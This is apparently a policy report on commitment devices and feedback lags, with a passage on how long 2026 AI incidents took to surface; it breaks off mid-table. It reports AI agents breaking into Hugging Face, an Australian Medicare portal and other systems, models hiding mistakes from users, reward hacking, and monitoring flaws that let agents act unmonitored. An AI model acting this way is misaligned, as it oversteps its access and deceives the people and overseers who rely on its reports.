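A large penalty isn't enough by itself. The dieters staked far more than the savers and failed more often, while the data-entry workers combined a heavy penalty with cautious targets. But people tend to choose penalties that are too small, so someone else may need to set a minimum. In John's model, a minimum that is too low doesn't prevent defaults and only makes them more expensive.

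Who holds the money also matters. John's bank collected a first deposit large enough to cover the minimum fee, so it never had to pursue a defaulter for that amount. It sent the fee to charity, which avoided any suspicion that it wanted customers to fail. The clinic in Punjab profited when patients missed visits, because it kept the money for those visits.

In John's trial, the deposits had fixed dates, so a breach became visible within weeks. The patients in Punjab could always go to the clinic the next week instead, so no single missed visit broke the contract until the six months were almost over. Carrera and colleagues estimate that a single target at the end of four weeks led gym members to come too rarely at first and then too often as the deadline approached. A promise with several intermediate dates should be harder to put off, but none of these researchers tested dates separately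 from the other features of their contracts.

The trials are less informative about how long the term should be. Contracts of four weeks and of six months both changed behaviour in some settings, but Bai, John, Carrera and their colleagues didn't randomly assign people to different lengths. Lasting effects may depend more on whether the behaviour gets easier with practice. A former smoker's cravings fade, which could explain why the smoking results lasted. Similarly, a developer that has built a good set of automated tests can run them again with little effort. Holding back a finished model doesn't get easier with practice, so developers would probably stop doing it once the commitment device ended.

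Escape clauses don't have to undermine a commitment. John's savers could withdraw without a penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move out of the area, and nobody did so in six months. They could also fall two deposits behind without losing the fee. These exceptions covered specific events that the bank could check, so they were hard to abuse.

### From patients to companies

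All these devices bind one person, who usually both makes the promise and has to keep it. In a company, the executive who signs may have left by the time the promise becomes hard to keep. The successor may feel no shame about breaking it, so a pledge that relies on personal embarrassment is much weaker. Money that the company has already handed over is still at stake whoever is in charge. A safety team that makes a promise while product managers control the budget and release dates is in much the same position as the savers with little say at home.

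The patients in Punjab also couldn't change their contracts after signing, whereas AI companies can rewrite their own safety policies. A company could therefore avoid even a very large penalty, so its commitment device needs an outside party to hold the deposit, judge whether a breach has occurred and approve any changes to the terms.

The trials didn't test the effect of rivals, because a gym member loses nothing when another member stays at home. Suppose a developer deposits $50 million and forfeits it if it releases a model without a promised two-month test. If each month of delay costs $20 million in sales, the developer loses less by running the test, but if a rival launches a similar model and the cost rises to $40 million a month, it loses less by forfeiting the deposit. A penalty set as a share of the revenue from the untested model would rise with the gain from skipping the test,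 much as the data-entry workers' penalty rose with their daily pay. An escape clause for competition would be risky, because a developer can almost always argue that a rival is about to overtake it.

Intermediate dates and outside checks should transfer well to AI safety commitments, since they depend on what others can see and not on willpower. A developer could promise to give an evaluator access by one date and a report by another, with a modest charge for missing either. It could also start with a small commitment and raise the stakes once its record shows how much pressure it needs. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest letting patients try incentives of different sizes before choosing a contract.

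Making the precaution cheaper may work better than any of these penalties. In Punjab, a plain discount did at least as well as a discount combined with a contract, and Carrera and colleagues estimate that paying everyone a little for each gym visit would be more efficient than their contracts. For AI developers, the equivalent would be publicly funded evaluators or shared test facilities. These would reduce the cost of testing and perhaps the time it takes, but wouldn't compensate a company for a lead it loses while waiting.

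## Public policies and corporate pledges with late results

Governments and large companies make promises that run for decades and must be kept through elections, recessions and changes of leadership. Researchers can't assign flood walls or independent central banks at random, so they compare places and years that may also differ in other ways. Their evidence on causes is therefore weaker than the evidence from the field trials, but it covers much longer delays.

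### Voters reward relief and overlook prevention

A flood wall costs money now but helps only when a flood comes, perhaps under another president. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters reward such spending. They matched federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties and similar units with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings in the vote, so a county's usual party loyalty or permanent exposure to storms couldn't explain the result.

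The president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Even the upper end of the margin of error for preparedness is less than a fifth of the estimated effect of relief.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. The savings estimates are averages over past projects, and the next project might save less because governments probably start with the most urgent ones.

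Healy and Malhotra's checks mostly count against present bias as the reason voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Voters responded about as strongly to relief over the full three years as to relief in the last year alone, so they weren't simply reacting to the most recent spending. They also ignored preparedness projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term, when the president could claim all the credit. And they rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals, not when it paid for collective work such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore prefer cash to public works, regardless of when the benefit arrives. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness that came as cash.

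However, these checks don't rule out an effect of the outcome lag. A finished flood wall shows its benefit only in a flood, and even then people see the damage that occurred, not the damage it prevented. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters gave more credit for the previous election cycle's preparedness spending in counties that had since suffered more damage. But in two of the four elections tested, a president of the other party had done that spending.

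Support for prevention can also fade before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its programme to strengthen the levees around New Orleans. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of its voters named flood protection as the top concern. The drop is very large, although the two surveys asked different questions and some repairs may have been complete by then.

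Prevention is popular when researchers ask people about it directly. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Respondents still preferred prevention when given a list of arguments for relief, and they gave imaginary governors more credit for investing in prevention than in relief. People may overstate their far-sightedness in surveys, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass about as often as other ballot measures.

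Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters rarely reward prevention because they rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. State legislators may add to the problem, because they wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief than prevention and so have little reason to publicise what they spend on prevention.

Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness*, tested how people respond when they do know the results. In November 2018, 810 people in flood-prone districts of southern Malawi each chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament. Hartmann randomly varied whether a candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan and whether the plan had limited the damage from a flood. The descriptions of relief work varied in the same way, with success meaning a donation to the village.

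Respondents gave candidates more credit for working on relief than for working on preparedness. But they rewarded a plan that had limited the damage about as much as a donation. Hartmann concludes that people want preparedness but doubt that it will work. There is suggestive evidence that respondents who happened to see several successful plans during the experiment gave more credit for effort in later rounds.

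The respondents in Malawi learned for certain that the plan had limited the damage, which no real voter can know. Voters seem to lack information at least as much as patience. If so, telling people that prevention matters would achieve little, because most already agree. A government would do better to show them, as credibly as it can, what a particular measure has prevented.

### Tired of the rules, or less afraid

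Pandemic rules require daily effort from citizens, unlike flood defences, which require little from most people. In 2020, many governments worried that people would tire of the rules. Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, using survey answers from 238,797 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020. They also used data on people's movements and government policies in 124 countries.

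Mask wearing rose steadily. Physical distancing declined, but the decline slowed and was followed by small rebounds in later months. If people had tired of precautions in general, they should have worn masks less too. Petherick and colleagues distinguish between a behaviour that demands little and becomes a habit and one that demands a lot and gets harder to bear. Other factors, such as better supplies and new mask rules, may also have increased mask wearing. The survey relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and they may have overstated their compliance.

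Fatigue is hard to tell apart from a response to lower risk. Suppose that someone stays at home whenever the danger of going out seems greater than the burden of staying in. In April, the danger is 10 and the burden is 5, so this person stays in. In July, the danger has fallen to 4, so the person goes out, but not from fatigue. In November, the danger is 10 again. If the person stays in, the summer outings were a response to lower risk. If the person goes out, the burden must have risen above 10, because of fatigue or something else, such as lost income.

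The late rebounds in distancing are consistent with people responding to risk, because infections rose again in many countries towards the end of the year. But lower risk can't explain the whole pattern, because it would also have made masks seem less necessary.

*Lockdown Fatigue* (Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio, 2021) estimated whether lockdowns of a given strictness achieved less the longer they lasted, using Oxford University's index of how strict each government's restrictions were. Lockdowns reduced both the spread of COVID-19 and deaths, but the effect on deaths was significantly weaker after four months of strict lockdown.

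Growing disobedience explains part of this, because lockdowns also did less and less to limit movement. But Goldstein and colleagues found that a given reduction in movement also did less for health as time went on. In a column for VoxEU, they reported no significant change in the effect on the reproduction rate, the average number of people each infected person infects. If fatigue were the main cause, that effect should have weakened too. Better treatment might also explain part of it, since a lockdown would then have fewer deaths to prevent. Governments also tend to tighten rules when they expect infections to rise, which makes the rules look less effective than they are.

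Other evidence for fatigue has a similar weakness. According to Carrier Management (2022), Joshi and colleagues found that movement recovered more strongly where lockdowns had first reduced it most. Joshi attributes this to cumulative restlessness, but a large drop also leaves more room for recovery, even without restlessness.

An AI company that relaxes a safeguard may be tired of the cost, or it may have learned that the model is less dangerous than it feared. Outsiders can tell which only if the company says beforehand what evidence would justify relaxing the safeguard.

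### Selling a drug before the proof arrives

It can take years to find out whether a drug helps cancer patients live longer. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a programme called accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early indicator, such as a shrinking tumour. The indicator must be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, the company promises to run a trial to confirm the benefit.

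Companies have often been late in keeping this promise. According to Premier Research, a company that runs clinical trials, a government inspector general reported in September 2022 that over a third of the drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of these, 34% had passed their original completion date. The second figure is better evidence of delay, because any recently approved drug will have an unfinished trial. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, cites 2023 research that found half of confirmatory studies were late. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in its commentary *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is* that some companies had no final plan for their trial, or no patients in it, more than a year after approval.

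Some deadlines for confirmatory trials were generous from the start. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, although its maker, Biogen, had not planned such a trial. The agency gave Biogen nine years to design and conduct one, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

Many of the drugs have not been shown to help patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved by this route between 2013 and 2017. Confirming trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless given 29 of the 46 regular approval, partly because it sometimes accepts a second early indicator as confirmation. A trial that shows no benefit doesn't prove that there is none, but patients had been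 taking these drugs for years without knowing whether the drugs would help them in these ways.

A confirming trial can also reveal harm. In June 2026, the cancer drug Tazverik came off the market for two of its uses after its confirming trial produced a safety warning, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Without the trial, doctors might have taken much longer to notice the problem.

The maker's financial incentives help explain the delays. Suppose that a drug earns 10 a month and has a 40% chance of failing its confirming trial. Once the drug is on sale, each month's delay in the result is worth 4 on average to the maker, because a drug that would fail stays on the market for another month. A successful trial may bring some extra sales, but the drug is already earning money. If the FDA instead refuses to approve the drug until the trial has begun, each month's delay in starting the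 trial costs the maker 10, which gives it a reason to start promptly.

After a drug is approved, even a conscientious company may struggle to recruit enough people for a trial. Many trials compare a drug with a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, and MedPath points out that few patients want to risk getting the placebo once doctors can prescribe the drug.

In 2022, Congress responded by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. *When is a Confirmatory Trial "Underway" or Conducted with "Due Diligence" Enough* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025) describes the draft guidance on this power that the FDA issued in January 2025. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the agency may sometimes require all patients to be enrolled in the trial before it approves the drug. It may also make exceptions, such as for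 some rare diseases, where starting a trial early can be hard.

The reform does more to get trials started than to get them finished. A company whose drug is already on sale still gains from a slow result, so the FDA also needs a credible threat of withdrawal, a process the 2022 law simplified. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'* notes that the word "underway" is open to interpretation. A stricter rule also delays some drugs that work, and the patients who would have taken them permanently lose the benefit.

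These figures show that a regulator has more influence before it gives permission than afterwards, but they can't establish how much good a promise does, because none of them shows how companies would behave without one. An AI developer that promises to study a model's effects after release is in the same position as the drug's maker. A customer or regulator could ask it to appoint the researchers, settle the method and begin collecting data before the release.

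### Climate targets that expired unnoticed

Drug companies make their promise to an agency that can take the product off the market, but most corporate climate targets are voluntary. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) identified 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020 and looked for the outcome of each target.

| Outcome of the 2020 target | Firms | Share |
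|---|---|---|
| Met (the remainder) | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | 88 | about 9% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

A target disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it and never gave the result. For example, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the Finnish airline Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when that year arrived. The company had instead set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

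The true failure rate depends on what happened to the 320 targets with no reported outcome. It was about 8% if the firms met all of them and 39% if they missed all of them. Firms have little reason to hide a success, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but firms can also stop reporting because of a merger or a change in accounting rules. The pandemic also reduced travel and production in 2020, which probably helped some firms meet targets they would otherwise have missed.

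Jiang and colleagues detected almost no consequences for firms that missed their targets. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes, and no significant worsening in media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. With only 88 failures, they could have missed a small effect. By contrast, firms' media coverage and environmental ratings improved when they first announced the targets.

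Investors may not have cared about the targets, or they may not have known the results. According to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the research, the media relied mostly on what firms disclosed, so a lack of awareness may explain the lack of penalties. A public register of targets and results could make a difference without any change in attitudes if investors were unaware, but it would change little if they don't care.

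Firms were rewarded when they announced their targets, but it wasn't clear whether they had met them until the deadline, when some firms had different managers. A firm that expected this had good reason to announce an ambitious target whether or not it could meet it.

*Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) reports that the number of corporate net zero targets grew during the year despite political opposition, and that open retreats were uncommon. But most of these targets are due decades from now. The 2020 targets suggest that the rarity of open retreats is poor evidence of how many promises firms will keep, because many targets disappear without an announcement.

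### Central banks and inflation

Monetary policy has survived long lags far better. When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowing becomes more expensive immediately. Households and firms then spend less, and firms gradually find it harder to raise prices. Most of the effect on inflation takes a year or more to appear, while jobs and sales often fall sooner.

A finance minister who faces an election in nine months would bear that cost and might leave the benefit to a successor. Many countries have therefore delegated interest rate decisions to a central bank. Parliament sets a goal, such as low and stable inflation, and the bank chooses the rate. The bank's leaders serve long, fixed terms, and the government can't dismiss them over a decision it dislikes. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* also treats the power to refuse to finance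 the government's deficit as part of a bank's independence. If a bank lacked that power, the government could make it create money to pay the government's bills.

Delegation lengthens the decision-maker's horizon, because a central bank governor with several years left in office will see the results. It also eases the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, because the politicians who might want a burst of inflation don't control interest rates.

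Countries with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, had average inflation of about 3% a year. In Italy, New Zealand and Spain, where governments had much more control over the central bank, it was over 7%.

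Countries choose their own institutions, which weakens this comparison. Suppose voters and banks in some countries dislike inflation so much that any government there would keep it at 3%, while governments elsewhere let it reach 7%. If only the first group sets up independent central banks, the comparison will show a gap of four percentage points even if independence has no effect.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, developed this objection with data for 1950 to 1989. Central bankers know that politicians can take away their independence, so they fight inflation consistently only if a powerful group will defend them. Posen argues that the financial sector is the most important such group, because inflation reduces the value of the money that lenders get back. In Posen's analysis, differences in how strongly the financial sector opposed inflation explain both which countries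 had independent central banks and which had low inflation. A country that makes its central bank independent without such support may therefore see no lasting fall in inflation.

Later research suggests that central bank independence does help lower inflation. *Inflation and central bank independence* accounts for the possibility that low inflation also leads countries to make their central banks more independent, and still finds a robust negative relationship between independence and inflation. This doesn't fully answer Posen, because a third factor, such as the public's dislike of inflation, could still affect both.

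A law that makes a central bank independent may also achieve less than intended. For *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues collected governors' biographies, press coverage and expert opinions from around the world. They found that political motives became more common in the appointment of governors after the 1980s, especially after major reforms meant to protect central banks from politics. Such appointments were associated with worse inflation. Once governments could no longer give governors orders, some evidently took more care to choose governors who would do what they wanted anyway. An AI company's safety board would have the same weakness if the chief executive chose its members.

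Elected politicians may still have reasons to leave a strict central banker in place. In a theoretical model by Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), voters know how competent the current government is but not how competent its challenger would be. Voters who dislike risk will put up with a mediocre government to avoid a possibly worse one. In this model, a central banker who is more averse to inflation increases the government's chance of re-election. If real elections work this way, politicians benefit from a strict central banker well before the effect on inflation appears, which would help to explain why the arrangement lasts.

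### Who could see a breach, and who cared

The table compares the five cases. Preparedness often involves no explicit promise, so a breach there means failing to spend on a worthwhile precaution.

| Case | Who could see a breach | How soon | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster preparedness | Anyone who studied the budget, but few voters | Within about a year for spending; after a disaster, if ever, for results | No detectable loss of votes |
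| Pandemic rules | Neighbours, police and companies with location data | Immediately, or within days | Disapproval or a fine, depending on the country |
| Confirming drug trials | The FDA and specialists | At a missed deadline, often years after approval | Rarely more than pressure to finish; at worst, loss of approval |
| Emissions targets | Careful readers of company reports | Usually within a year or so of the target date | No detectable penalty |
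| Monetary policy | Financial markets, the press and parliament | The same day for interest rates; monthly for inflation | Opposition from lenders and, later, higher inflation |

Quick detection wasn't enough, since distancing declined even though people could see immediately when a neighbour ignored the rules. Publishing the budgets and company reports wasn't enough either, because hardly anyone had a reason to look at them. Central banks, by contrast, have a well-organised audience that follows every decision. Bondholders can't tell for a year or more whether a rise in interest rates was wise, but they know the same day whether the bank has acted. They lose money if it gives in to pressure, so they have a strong reason to object at once.

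A short compliance lag can therefore make up for a long outcome lag, as long as someone with influence has a stake in the promise. Five cases can't prove this, since they differ in many other ways. For example, a central bank doesn't lose business by being cautious, because no rival issues the same currency, but an AI developer that delays a release can lose business to competitors.

Drug companies had little to fear from breaking their promise once the FDA had approved a drug, so Congress moved part of the obligation to before approval, when the companies still needed the agency's permission. This works without public attention, but only if an authority can refuse permission.

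Lenders defend low inflation because it benefits them. Insurers, or companies that AI agents have already broken into, might defend AI safety for a similar reason. They would benefit from safeguards quite soon and could afford experts to check them. But lenders have much less reason to defend other goals of monetary policy, such as full employment. Insurers would similarly press developers to prevent the harms that appear in claims, but would have little reason to care about a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

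## How long AI training and release decisions take to show their effects

The AI decisions whose effects can be dated took from a few days to about 15 months to show them, while levees and emissions targets can take decades. But AI developers also make decisions much faster than governments build levees, so in three months they can make several decisions before seeing the results of the first. Most of the dates come from 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during training and tests, and the agents' developers had to work out afterwards what had happened.

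### Eight incidents and their dates

The table shows when each event happened and when the developer, those affected and the public learned of it. All dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the date is missing.

| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Those affected were told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 20 July | Hugging Face found it first | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
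| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Another OpenAI hack affects the New South Wales government | About the end of September | – | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |
| OpenAI's agents take over a disused German wiki | Spring | – | – | Early September |
| OpenAI's model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | Probably 25 May | – | 16 September |
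| OpenAI's agents put work files on the public internet | April | – | – | 16 September |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | – | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini hacks into three companies | May | – | – | About 19 September |

In at least five of the eight cases, the public learned of the event about three months or more after it happened. In the two quickest cases, somebody was watching at the time. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems, and OpenAI had begun monitoring its agents in real time before the second hack in New South Wales.

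### Hugging Face: nine days, or almost eight weeks

Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told Satter, Seetharaman and Cai that the intrusion at the company lasted from 11 to 13 July (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). The agents did much of their work within 13 hours. Hugging Face contained the attack and described it in a blog post on 16 July. People familiar with the investigation told Satter and colleagues that OpenAI realised only after this post that its own agent was responsible. The two companies first talked on about 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, and OpenAI spoke publicly about the incident the next day. OpenAI said the news report contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

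OpenAI may have been responding to more than the blog post. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the alert that set off its response was about its agents' activity inside its own research systems, which was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, dates an important part of that activity to 19 July. OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate if its agents had left its own systems alone.

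OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to understand the problem, but it had useful information earlier. By 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, an internal team had noticed models reaching the open internet from tests that were supposed to be isolated. On 27 June, 14 days before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Counted from the May observation, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to understand the problem.

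OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response, but says this is clear only in hindsight. A company that runs huge numbers of tests also receives alerts that lead nowhere, and it's unclear from this case how many. Still, the response was delayed because the staff who saw the warnings didn't recognise how serious they were, and faster logging alone wouldn't have changed that.

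### The Medicare portal: 97 days in six steps

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figures, it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

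Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November make this the best-documented lag of the year. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) until the prime minister's office heard of the breach. The date of the public announcement is from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). All dates are in Canberra time.

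| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team records the incident | By 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 |
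| The government tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI notified the government just under 83 days after the agent entered the portal. The agent entered between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time, and the email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. A common figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the date in the United States, to 10 September, the date in Australia.

Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it had begun to review past training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Services Australia hadn't noticed anything. If the agents hadn't broken into Hugging Face, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden for much longer, or for good, so the 54 days are a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI would normally find such a breach.

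The next 29 days had a different cause. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident and still needed time to investigate, but the company could have sent a short warning at any point. When it did write, it used an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian politicians on 6 October. He said the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

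The remaining 14 days passed inside the Australian government. Officials had to spend part of that time checking that the claim was true, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body most likely to recognise what the email meant. A law requiring developers to report sooner would not have shortened this part of the delay.

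Discovering the Medicare breach sooner might have helped Hugging Face, because it happened 22 days before the intrusion there began. If OpenAI had detected the breach in two days, it would have had almost three weeks to review its other tests. OpenAI might have missed this chance too, since it didn't stop after the warnings in May and June. But an agent inside a foreign government's health service would probably have been harder to dismiss than odd traffic on OpenAI's own network.

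OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring and says its current systems would have detected the Medicare activity and called in staff immediately. The second New South Wales case gives this claim some support, since OpenAI alerted the state's government within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. But this is only one case, and the alert came at about the time of a national scandal over the slow response to the first breach, so its speed may have been due to public pressure, better monitoring or both.

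The monitoring also has weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

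### Incidents that developers knew about

OpenAI disclosed the attack one day after its first contact with Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already announced it. Disclosure often took longer when no victim had come forward. Officials at OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, but chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it in early September. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it.

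Anthropic took less time once it began looking. It searched its evaluation records after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and published its findings on 30 July, at most nine days after the search began. But the affected tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had therefore held the evidence for up to four months without knowing what it contained. Google confirmed the May intrusions in September, between 111 and 141 days after they happened. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

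On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of cases from earlier months. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so the public waited 114, 69 and 38 days to learn of them. The waits differed because OpenAI was collecting cases to publish together. It now plans to publish each case soon after observing it, even if it hasn't yet fixed the problem. OpenAI's senior safety staff still decide which cases to investigate further, and the company has yet to develop more objective criteria for disclosure.

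One of the six cases may have taken especially long to come to light. The Indian Express describes a test in October 2025 in which a model couldn't find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. This test closely resembles a case that Financial Express lists as discovered on 25 May. If they are the same case, OpenAI took seven to eight months to notice it and almost four more to tell the public.

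### Faults that training builds in

Training changes a model's weights according to the rewards it receives, so a badly designed reward can teach a habit that appears much later, in a different task. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that in one training run, agents had increasingly learned to get around their environment when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. Some had earned positive rewards for this. Sabin reports that one agent copied an answer it was supposed to work out itself and received credit for completing the task.

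Nobody could have seen this from the rewards alone, because copied and honest answers both counted as correct. OpenAI published the finding on 26 August, after a real attack prompted an investigation. The finding shows that training may have reinforced some of the behaviours involved in the attack, but it doesn't prove that these rewards caused it.

On 9 July, OpenAI discovered that several copies of a model had written instructions into summaries of their work to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users. This happened during the training of the GPT-5.6 series. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in that series, was on the market by 24 July, but the public didn't learn of the problem until 16 September. Customers therefore used Sol for at least 54 days without knowing to ask whether OpenAI had fixed the fault. OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour before release, and it warned that individual reports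 aren't evidence of how common such behaviour is.

A fault in training also takes longer to correct than a fault in a network. OpenAI paused training because of the September incident, blocked live internet access in its research environments, and was training again by 1 October. But if a model has learned a bad habit from months of rewards, its developer may have to find the faulty tasks, retrain the model and repeat the tests. Any later model trained on the same tasks may have the habit too.

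A correction can exist for months before anyone benefits from it. In the autumn, while testing its new defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had removed the cause from the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they hadn't released a new version, so users kept the flawed program until after OpenAI's discovery.

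### Harms to users

When a model's behaviour is common and easy to see, users can expose it within days. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

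Rare and serious harms take much longer to surface. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. The lawsuit came about 15 months after the model's release, and it opened the dispute about the cause without settling it. A case like this comes to light only if a family finds the conversations, suspects a connection and is willing to go to court.

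Researchers could settle some of these questions without waiting for a court, but they would need very large studies of users. Suppose that a serious harm affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, and that a new version of a chatbot raises this to 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 16 million user-years of data for each version. A popular chatbot can supply that much use within months. Researchers would also need to know which users came to harm, which companies mostly don't know, and to compare two groups of users who differed only in the version they used.

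### Several decisions behind

OpenAI made at least two major release decisions between the Medicare breach and its email to the Australian government. It released GPT-5.6 Sol generally during the summer and began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Astra rollout began one week before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, but at least 22 days after its security team had recorded the breach. OpenAI could therefore take the breach into account when it released Astra, while the government and Astra's customers could not, so the number of outstanding decisions depends on whose knowledge is considered.

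The model that entered the Medicare portal wasn't meant for release, so the breach might not have changed either decision. The breach was more relevant to how OpenAI ran its training and tests. Until OpenAI blocked live internet access in September, it repeated the decision that had led to the breach each time it started a test with a similar set-up. If a team had started one such test a week, about eight would have begun before OpenAI recorded the breach. The actual number was probably much higher, because OpenAI's review covered billions of runs.

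Public releases came quickly too. After Astra, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, the safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Counting from Astra, the intervals are 34, 19 and 10 days, an average of three weeks. These steps aren't equally large, since one is an update and OpenAI presented Terra's documentation as an addendum to Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra were between six and eleven weeks apart, so two months is a reasonable estimate of the interval between major models.

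The next table divides four of the lags by these two intervals. The results are rough because the calculation uses the same figures for every release.

| Feedback | Lag in days | Outstanding at one decision every three weeks | Outstanding at one every two months |
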